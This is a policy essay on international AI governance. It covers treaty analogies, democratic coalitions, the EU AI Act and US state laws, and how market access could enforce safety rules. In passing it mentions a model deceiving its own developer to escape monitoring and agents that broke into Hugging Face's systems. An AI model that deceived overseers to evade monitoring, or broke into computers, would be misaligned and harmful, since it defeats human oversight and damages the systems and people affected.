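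The United States and the Soviet Union could not dictate the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and regular conferences to review progress. The treaty still binds the two superpowers less strictly than most other members, because it allows them and three other countries to keep their nuclear weapons and sets no deadline for disarmament. A US-China pact that grew into a global AI treaty might follow the same pattern, with strict rules for newcomers and vague ones for the two leaders. That would be a serious flaw, because nearly all frontier AI developers are in those two countries.

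The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was effective because other institutions carried it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Reactor operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium. National authorities collect these accounts and report to the IAEA, whose inspectors take measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. If the figures don't match and the state cannot explain why, the agency can refer the matter to the Security Council.

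For a long time, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all now have nuclear weapons.

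Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspections of their nuclear plants because the plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors might use visits for industrial espionage. But they also thought that showing Moscow they were not building a bomb would give the Soviets less reason to attack. An AI laboratory that helps design medicines, weapons and banking software would be much harder to isolate.

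The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not remove the need for further cooperation among suppliers. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The NPT is therefore a better argument for a US-China pact that leads to binding rules elsewhere than for one that replaces them.

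### What AI changes

Governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy. An American president could order the air force to scrap its missiles, but would need legal authority over OpenAI or Anthropic to give those companies a comparable order. International agreements can still cover private companies. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial factories and the IAEA checks private power stations, and in both cases national law obliges the owners to cooperate. However, AI developers know far more about their products than the officials who would regulate them, and they change those products constantly.

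AI models are also easy to copy. Inspectors could watch a crew crush or burn a missile and know it was gone, but a developer can delete a model in front of an inspector and keep another copy in a different building. A pact could therefore verify more easily that a developer had tested a model before release than that it had destroyed one afterwards.

Slow negotiations are a bigger problem for the limits on AI development than for the simpler promises. The INF talks lasted seven years, and only four have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Soviet SS-20 missile changed little during the talks, so negotiators did not have to keep redefining what they were limiting. A limit on AI training that took seven years to negotiate could be irrelevant by the time it took effect.

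Negotiators can better keep up with changes in AI by putting only the main duties in the agreement and leaving technical details to a permanent body. The INF Treaty set up a joint commission that settled disputes and worked out inspection procedures after the treaty was in force. An AI commission could revise test methods in the same way. But it would need the authority to act quickly, and Trump and Xi would each have to trust their own officials with decisions that could slow their country's leading companies. The Incidents at Sea agreement took seven months to negotiate, and the 2015 cyber promise took about two weeks. If AI keeps changing as fast as it has since 2022, agreements of similar scope are the most likely to be ready in time.

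## Which democracies would join, and what binding rules they could write

The European Union is the only coalition of democracies that applies common binding rules to frontier models. Elsewhere there are proposals, voluntary declarations with overlapping signatories, and a few national and state laws that differ in whom they cover and what they require. A coalition would have to develop common rules from these, whether or not the United States joined.

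### The American-led plan

Amodei's plan starts with an American law that would require outside tests of AI models above an unspecified threshold of computing power. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of the four risks the tests cover, which include cyberattacks and automated research. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect several private organisations to do so. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft.

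In the international half of the plan, each country would keep full authority over its own affairs and write rules compatible with the others', so that a company could satisfy several regulators with the same work. All legal force would therefore come from national statutes, not from the coalition. Members would also share chips, defend each other against hostile AI, coordinate economic policy if AI destroyed jobs, and reject AI-powered repression. These commitments go much further than a testing regime, and each extra condition gives some country a reason to stay out.

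On 17 June Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers had lunch with the G7 leaders in Evian, France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports what they asked for. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In September OpenAI also asked for American leadership, warning that without it a fragmented system would take hold around the United States, according to diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*.

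All three men run companies that would gain from a single rulebook. It would spare them repeating similar tests in every market, and a compulsory test that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. Brookings calls the Evian proposal self-serving but still advises the G7 to accept it, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. That advice is sensible because the companies know more than anyone about how to test a frontier model but have an obvious reason to prefer technical standards to rules on penalties or liability.

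An American-led coalition would also require its members to trust Washington with their supply of AI. On 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

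### Plans that do not wait for Washington

The September Call for Control has more endorsers than any other plan that leaves out the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The number has probably grown, because in October Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr wrote that more than 30 leaders had endorsed what appears to be the same text.

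The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the endorsers as urging binding safety measures, which somewhat overstates the Call. In the text quoted by Asianet Newsable, they ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a company can drop any test it imposes on itself. In the paragraph addressed to governments, they do not ask for a law.

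Some of the endorsers' countries, such as Bahrain and Kazakhstan, are clearly not democracies, while Turkey and Singapore are harder to classify. Both hold contested elections, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has classed Turkey as "not free" and Singapore as "partly free".

LaForge and Orr go further than the Call. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their commentary for Project Syndicate, says they want middle powers to require pre-release tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. The members would also share test facilities and monitor incidents together. LaForge and Orr hope the members will agree on an agenda, including red lines that no developer may cross, by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The countries they name include India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, but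 none of those four appears in Asianet Newsable's list of the Call's first endorsers, so most of the governments whose markets the plan needs have not volunteered.

Japan did sign the Paris declaration on 9 November, as did Britain and France, which had been missing from the September list. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatories, including Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone. The text is more specific than the Call. Developers promise to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agree to publish the harmless parts of their test results in a common format. One sentence commits the signatories to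 "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this commitment has no effect in countries without such standards.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. The Paris Call has no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report says Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so it is uncertain whether Japan would accept common rules. Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan listed no EU officials among the participants, so the EU, the one body that already has a common binding law for frontier models, was apparently not in the discussion.

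A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes instead that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would give a coalition direct legal authority over at least one leading developer, and Washington could not cut off its members' access to the model. But it would also add another competitor to the race, and it would not by itself make American or Chinese models safer.

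### Supply-chain agreements are a separate matter

The existing agreements that include the United States concern the materials, machines and infrastructure behind AI. VOA reports that Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, to rely less on suppliers that could use that dependence to pressure them. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists ten later members, including the European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Argentina and Chile. Under the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partner governments will draw up a joint list of technologies to protect, from chip design to rare earths. They will also set up working groups on innovation, AI adoption, supply chains and security, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure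 AI supply chains* (2026).

| Text | Governments | United States? | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | At least 19 countries and the EU | Yes | Supply chains | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission at first | No | Model safety | None |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 9 | No | Model safety | None |
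| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 at first | Yes | Supply chains | None |

None of the Call's first endorsers signed both the Paris call and the San Francisco Declaration in November. A US official told the Financial Times he expected the Netherlands to sign the declaration a week after the others, which would have made it the first to sign both.

A supply-chain pact and an agreement on safety rules need different members. The pact needs countries with mines, ports, chip factories or money, and it works by excluding others. Safety rules work better the more countries adopt them. Germany would be no less safe if Kazakhstan required the same tests, but advanced chips sent to an unreliable partner could end up with a rival. A coalition that combines the two, as Amodei's would, has to apply the stricter membership test to both.

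### Laws already in force or about to be

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law a coalition could build on. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and follow EU copyright law. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, including by attacking their defences, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, but the law binds providers whether or not they sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

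On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. By early December, no fine on the developer of a general-purpose model was publicly known. Four months is too short to judge how strict the Commission will be, because it must send a company preliminary findings and hear the company's answer before fining it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

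California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, report how each new model did against that plan, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Amodei describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported, and says governments now have to go beyond them. The federal government is also hostile to state AI laws, and in December 2025 it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

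South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies that do enough business in Korea must appoint a local representative. The penalties are tiny, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

| Law | Models it covers | Can a regulator stop a release? | Highest fine |
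|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | Yes, once the model is on the market | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶, from companies of the same size | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
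| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Above 10²⁶, if also at the technical frontier | It can order a company to correct a violation | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

These laws already conflict in small ways. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives it 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The laws also define incidents differently. California counts a loss of control as a safety incident only if it injures or kills someone, though its law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. A company whose agent broke into computers in all three places could have to file three reports on three dates, or find that one of the breaches was not reportable. The developers' complaint about splintering is fair, although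 so far the result has mostly been extra paperwork.

The only treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. The United States signed the convention under Biden, as did Britain, Israel and the EU. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to take effect. The convention binds states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The governments negotiating it were mostly friendly and had similar laws, but they could not agree to bind private developers. The United States and several others pressed to leave companies out, and the final text lets each party decide how to deal with them. It also exempts national security and sets no fines.

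The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is almost the opposite. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it includes most of the leading American developers. Of these six, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call. The Associated Press reported that all six promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might be liable for misleading its customers, but one that openly withdrew would break no law. The EU's rules are weaker on some points, such as outside auditors, but no developer can withdraw from them and keep selling in Europe.

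### Who could join, and how they would vote

A coalition could admit countries by their type of government or by the rules they adopt. The first method requires deciding which countries are democracies. If members admitted only countries that Freedom House rates "free", they would have to turn away Singapore and also India, which has been rated "partly free" since 2021. India signed the San Francisco Declaration, and LaForge and Orr want it in their coalition. A looser standard would probably let in Turkey and, for the same reasons, its rivals, and every decision would become a diplomatic quarrel.

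The second method is more practical. A country would join by passing the common rules into law and showing that a competent regulator, independent of the developers, enforces them. Amodei suggests a similar approach, starting with democracies and later admitting other countries that meet the coalition's standards. But his standards include rejecting AI-powered repression. The Emirates or Bahrain might not accept that condition, and it has little to do with testing a model for biological dangers. The coalition could open the rules to any country that enforces them and share secret test questions, chips and intelligence only with a smaller group.

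American states could adopt the coalition's rules even if the United States did not join. The Constitution forbids states to sign treaties, but California or New York could pass a law with the same text as the coalition's. California did something similar in 2014, when it linked its carbon market with Quebec's. The first Trump administration sued, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020. Because the largest American AI developers have their headquarters in California, an identical law there would achieve much of what federal membership would, unless Congress overrode it or the courts struck it down.

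Voting rules would decide who controls the coalition. If every member had a veto, a country could protect developers based there from any decision. If each member had one vote, Iceland would count as much as Germany. Votes could instead reflect the size of each economy, with 65 percent of the total needed for a decision. If the members were the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia, rough figures for 2025 would give the United States about 46 percent, enough to block any decision alone. The EU, with about a third, would need one partner, such as Japan or Britain, to do the same. Without the United States, the EU would have nearly 60 percent, and the other members would have reason to fear that they were merely adopting European law.

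Members could require large majorities to change the basic duties but let a technical committee update the tests by simple majority. One reason for that flexibility is Amodei's warning, based on Anthropic's own safety policy, about fixing a company's requirements in advance. Those that turn out to matter very little, he says, can take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

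### What the common rules would have to settle

The members would first have to choose a threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations already counts as a systemic risk in Europe but falls below the threshold in California and South Korea. The lower threshold covers more models, including some that are no longer remarkable, while the higher one misses small models that developers have made very capable by other means. The AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. California's revenue test is easier to exploit, because a new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but few customers would escape most of the duties.

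The coalition could next require common tests. The Paris call points to an existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes from Britain, Japan, the United States and elsewhere compare methods. The network can recommend a test but cannot require one. In November, according to Libnanews, the British and Japanese leaders offered their countries' AI safety institutes as a source of expertise, so the coalition could build on existing work.

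Members would want to recognise each other's test results, because developers would waste months if every regulator repeated every test. Agreeing to do so can take a long time even among allies. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement stalled until they rewrote it in 2017, and American officials did not finish assessing the EU's national authorities until 2019. They insisted on judging each authority separately because the reliability of a certificate depends on the competence of the inspector who issued it. A coalition with five capable testing bodies could probably move faster than one that had to assess thirty.

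Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He does not mention that the FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed the FAA's weak oversight, among other causes. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate to developers, because the people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer. Private auditors would help only if the developer could not choose the most lenient one. The regulator could assign the auditor, charge the developer a fixed fee, and retest a sample of models itself.

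After the second MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March, and the FAA, its home regulator, only on 13 March. If the others had been obliged to accept the FAA's certificate until the FAA withdrew it, passengers would have kept flying on the aircraft in the meantime. A coalition agreement should therefore let any member immediately suspend an AI model in its own market. The suspension might lapse after 30 days unless a majority of members confirmed it. If they did, every member would have to apply it, and the home regulator could not block it alone.

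None of the four laws in the table requires approval before a model goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the developer tests its own model and releases it, and the Commission may intervene later. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped after negotiations with the governor, and the final law closely follows California's. Approval in advance is thus the biggest change Amodei proposes. It matters most for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw one comes too late once people have copied it.

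Rules on internal deployment are the hardest to write. The AI Act's preamble says its duties may not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving anyone else and do not affect people's rights. California goes further and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use. The Paris call's promise on shutdown is voluntary. A stricter rule could require a developer to complete the first test of a new model before its own staff run it as an agent with internet access. This rule would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July if it treated a developer's own security testing as use. But a regulator in Paris has no practical way to check what happens in an office in San Francisco. Without American law, a coalition's rules on internal deployment would bind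 mainly Mistral, Cohere and a few smaller developers.

### Whether a small group should write the rules

Ryan complains that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits, although poor countries with weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed to AI's risks. He proposes giving the most exposed states a central part in setting standards for tests and incident reports, and starting work on verification in the UN General Assembly. He also wants a body with broader membership than any coalition to certify the most dangerous models and restrict them if necessary. He thinks such a body would have a legitimacy that a club of rich countries lacks.

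Kenya has as much at stake as Canada, but the broader the body, the harder it would be to give it the power to stop a model's release. Its members would include the United States and China, and neither has shown any willingness to let others restrict its developers. The Council of Europe's experience suggests that even a much friendlier group waters down duties on companies. Meanwhile, each new generation of models would go on sale under whatever national laws existed.

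A small group could act sooner and admit others later. Two financial bodies grew this way, and Brookings cites both as models for enforceable standards. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it began with 16 members, nearly all of them rich democracies. It has no treaty and writes only recommendations, but members turn them into national law, inspect each other, and publish lists of countries with poor controls. Banks then treat those countries with suspicion. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010. Central bankers from about ten rich countries founded the other body, the Basel Committee, in 1974. It admitted China and India in 2009, while it was working on new capital rules after the financial crisis.

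Members that joined these bodies late had to accept many rules they had not written, so Ryan's objection still has some force. A coalition could reduce the unfairness by giving outsiders observer seats while it drafts the rules, publishing drafts for comment and setting a date for a full revision in which new members would vote. The groups that exclude the United States have made a better start on involving outsiders than Amodei's plan has, since the leaders of Kenya and South Africa endorsed the Call and Sierra Leone signed in Paris, although signing a finished text gives a country much less influence than helping to write it.

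The Lowy essay uses Turkey and India to show how hard it is to agree on which countries count as democracies, and Hindustan Times's list of endorsers clearly illustrates the same problem. Members would not have to resolve it before they start. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could write common tests without settling any other country's status. The dispute would return whenever a country applied, but by then there would be rules to judge the applicant against.

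Delay has its own risks, because China is recruiting countries too. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai, which China presents as open to all and especially useful to developing countries. Governments without AI companies of their own are probably attracted by access to models, training and computing power rather than by any particular safety standard. A coalition that offered them only a list of tests would have trouble competing. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would let it present draft common rules to China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

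## How market access can be used to enforce the rules, and where it fails

Market leverage means making sales, supplies or contracts depend on compliance with a rule. For example, a European regulator can decide what a San Francisco company may sell in Europe, even though it has no power to search the company's office. A coalition that included the United States would need this leverage mainly against Chinese developers, while middle powers acting without the United States would need it against nearly all the leading developers.

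### What a coalition could withhold

| Instrument | Who controls it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sale | Each member's lawmakers and regulators | The developer can leave, or sell a different version there |
| Fines on worldwide turnover | The EU, for general-purpose models | Hard to collect from a company with no assets or customers in Europe |
| Public procurement | Ministries, armed forces, public hospitals | Covers only what the state buys |
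| Cloud and data-centre access | Mostly American companies, and the states where the buildings stand | The developer can move its work elsewhere |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Slow to take effect, and costly for the supplier |

LaForge and Orr's plan for middle powers, which PYMNTS summarised, relies mainly on setting conditions for sale. Italy has shown that even one country can win concessions this way. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let people opt out of having their data used to train models. Those changes cost OpenAI little, whereas a long safety test would cost far more.

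The EU calculates its largest fines from worldwide turnover, so a company cannot shrink the penalty by keeping its European sales small. But the authorities still have to collect the fines. European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from online photographs, about €100 million in total. Clearview has no European business to lose and has largely ignored the fines.

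Procurement is the easiest instrument to adopt, since a government only has to decide what it will buy. Since 2014 Britain has required suppliers bidding for some public contracts to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate. Governments can also use their contracts to settle unrelated disputes. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon.

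The United States has the advantage in cloud computing. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 percent. A member state can bar data centres on its soil from running untested models, but the developer can run them in Virginia instead.

Chipmaking equipment gives the Netherlands and Japan less influence in practice than in theory. The Dutch government could refuse to let ASML supply factories whose chips go to untested developers. But those factories also make chips for phones and cars, and the machines they already own would keep working for years. The US government also claims authority over many of these sales because the equipment contains American technology.

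A coalition's power over a developer depends most on how much of the developer's sales come from its members, and developers publish little about that. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude chatbot came from outside the United States, but that figure includes free users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports revenue by region. In 2024 it earned 49 percent of its revenue, which comes mostly from advertising, in the United States and 29 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If AI sales follow a similar pattern, a coalition that includes the United States would account for well over half of a leading American developer's revenue, and one built around the EU and Britain would account for perhaps a quarter.

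### When a developer would comply

A developer that cares only about profit complies if it would lose more by leaving the coalition's market than by following the rules:

share of sales in the coalition × revenue × profit margin > cost of compliance

A hypothetical developer has $60 billion in annual revenue and a 50 percent margin, so it makes $30 billion in profit. Complying with the rules would cost it $2 billion a year, with $0.5 billion going to testing and paperwork and $1.5 billion in profit lost worldwide from releasing its models later. It therefore complies if the coalition accounts for more than 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7 percent, of its sales.

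Three countries with 3 percent of sales each could not make this developer comply separately, but they could together, with 9 percent. This is the main argument for acting as a coalition. If the developer sees only an even chance that regulators will shut it out, the share the coalition needs rises to 13.3 percent. A fine alone might not be enough. At 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the AI Act's maximum for this company would be $1.8 billion, so paying it once a year would cost slightly less than complying. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is a stronger threat.

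So far the developer has had to choose between leaving the coalition's market and complying everywhere. Suppose it can instead sell a separate, tested version in the coalition, which costs $0.3 billion a year to maintain. It still pays the $0.5 billion for testing, but the delay now reduces its profit only in the coalition's market. The table gives the annual cost of each choice in billions of dollars.

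| Coalition's share of sales | Leave | Comply everywhere | Sell a separate version | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.83 | Leave |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | Separate version |
| 30% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 | Separate version |
| 85% | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.08 | Comply everywhere |

The coalition now needs to account for only 2.8 percent of the developer's sales for the developer to stay in its market and accept its terms there. But if the coalition's share is between 2.8 and 80 percent, the developer releases an untested version everywhere else. Testing only the coalition's version would protect its consumers from a faulty product, but it would do much less to prevent a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, because a criminal could use the untested version to prepare either one from anywhere.

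With a 30 percent share, the developer would comply everywhere only if a separate version cost more than $1.05 billion a year. Real developers may be closer to that threshold than the example assumes, because training a frontier model is so expensive that they usually train one and adapt it. A danger that testers find in the coalition's version therefore probably exists in the other version too. Everybody may benefit if the developer responds to the tests by retraining the model, but nobody outside Europe benefits if it only adds a filter to European accounts.

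### What earlier trade measures achieved

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article for the way EU rules spread through markets without a treaty. She gave five conditions for it: the market is large, its regulators are competent, its rules are strict, customers cannot easily move elsewhere, and the company cannot cheaply run different versions of its business. Europe meets the first four reasonably well for AI. The invented example shows why the fifth matters so much.

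Data protection is the best-known case, and the results were mixed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers everywhere. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept them out of the law's reach. Some American newspapers blocked European readers. The law had a wider effect on other governments. Brazil copied much of it, and Japan and South Korea obtained European Commission decisions that their laws protect Europeans' data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

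The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put pressure directly on states. From 1990, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They later banned exports of the chemicals to non-members, as well as trade with them in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could prove they were following the rules were exempt. South Korea, which exported many goods covered by the ban, joined in 1992, and every state eventually did.

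The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members was only part of the reason countries joined. Substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals became available, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch, which helped to bring in China and India. The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as cleaned circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty with software, drugs or designs that a company had produced using an untested model, because nothing in the finished product would reveal the model's use.

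In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculated how large a penalty on outsiders would have to be to get them to join. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated a club whose members agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. At a carbon price of $25 per tonne, a tariff of about 2 or 3 percent brought in most regions. At $50, it took about 5 percent, and at $100, even 10 percent was not enough for full membership. By analogy, a coalition that sets a demanding test for AI needs to control access to a bigger market than one that sets an easy test.

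Nordhaus assumed that the countries facing the tariff would not retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. The EU had already faced retaliation after it required airlines, from January 2012, to hold emission permits for every flight to or from its airports, including the part outside European airspace. The cost was only a few euros a ticket, and every airline reported its emissions as required except ten from China and India.

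China then told its airlines not to take part and held up Airbus orders worth more than $10 billion. In November 2012 Barack Obama signed a law that allowed the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. That same month the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency adopted a weaker global scheme, probably in part because of the European threat.

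The airlines' calculation came out as the formula predicts, but the EU still retreated. The formula describes a company's choice, but the company's government can also intervene, either by forbidding the company to comply or by retaliating against the coalition for demanding compliance.

### American pressure on Europe's digital rules

Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over the EU's treatment of American technology companies. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, he threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxed American digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July the European Commission found that Google had broken the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, by the way it ranked search results and limited app developers (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens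 EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). It fined Google about $1 billion. Trump promised to retaliate (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*) and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

Trump had apparently not formally opened the investigation by late November, since a conservative opinion piece in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to do so on 28 November. The pressure continued over a related subject, a Europe-wide digital levy. When EU leaders revived the idea, the State Department told Politico that it opposed the plan, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

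The legal process for imposing such tariffs has become slower. Cotidianul's *Uniunea Europeană respinge noile tarife vamale impuse de Trump* reports that the Supreme Court struck down Trump's 2025 "reciprocal" tariffs, so his administration now relies on investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which involve hearings and public comments before a tariff takes effect. In November, the administration used Section 301 to propose a 15 percent tariff on the EU over alleged industrial overcapacity. It could investigate European AI fines in the same way.

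A fine on an American developer under the AI Act would probably provoke the same response, although none of these disputes concerned AI safety. Washington would have the financial advantage. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add up to €5.3 billion a year in duties, more than five times the Google fine. The exporters who would pay, such as German carmakers and French winegrowers, have nothing to do with AI and would lobby against a rule that gives each person only a little protection.

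The US can more easily pressure smaller economies into changing their rules. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU fined Google despite the June threat. A middle power that enforced a common rule alone would be exposed to the same kind of pressure as Canada, so coalition members would need to promise a joint response when Washington punished one of them. Neither the September Call nor the Paris declaration contains such a promise.

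European politicians sometimes make it easier for Americans to argue that the EU fines companies for profit. Townhall quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling the money from a Google fine "a new revenue stream" for the EU budget. A coalition would be harder to accuse of this if it paid its AI fines into a fund for safety research or to the victims of an incident.

Developers can also apply pressure by withholding products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the United States and Britain. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months that year, and Apple released its AI features on European iPhones about five months after the American launch. All three companies eventually released these products in the EU, where they make a lot of money. Meta has been more persistent with its free models, and the licences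 of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 deny companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images. Meta blamed uncertainty about European rules, but it also had little direct revenue at stake because it gave the models away.

These delays were somewhat inconvenient for Europeans, but going without the best models for a long time would be more serious for hospitals, programmers and people who defend computer networks. A threat to bar a model is believable only if the coalition's own voters and businesses can do without it for a while.

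### How Washington cut off two models

In June 2026 the American government gave its allies an unplanned test of this. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its sister model, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

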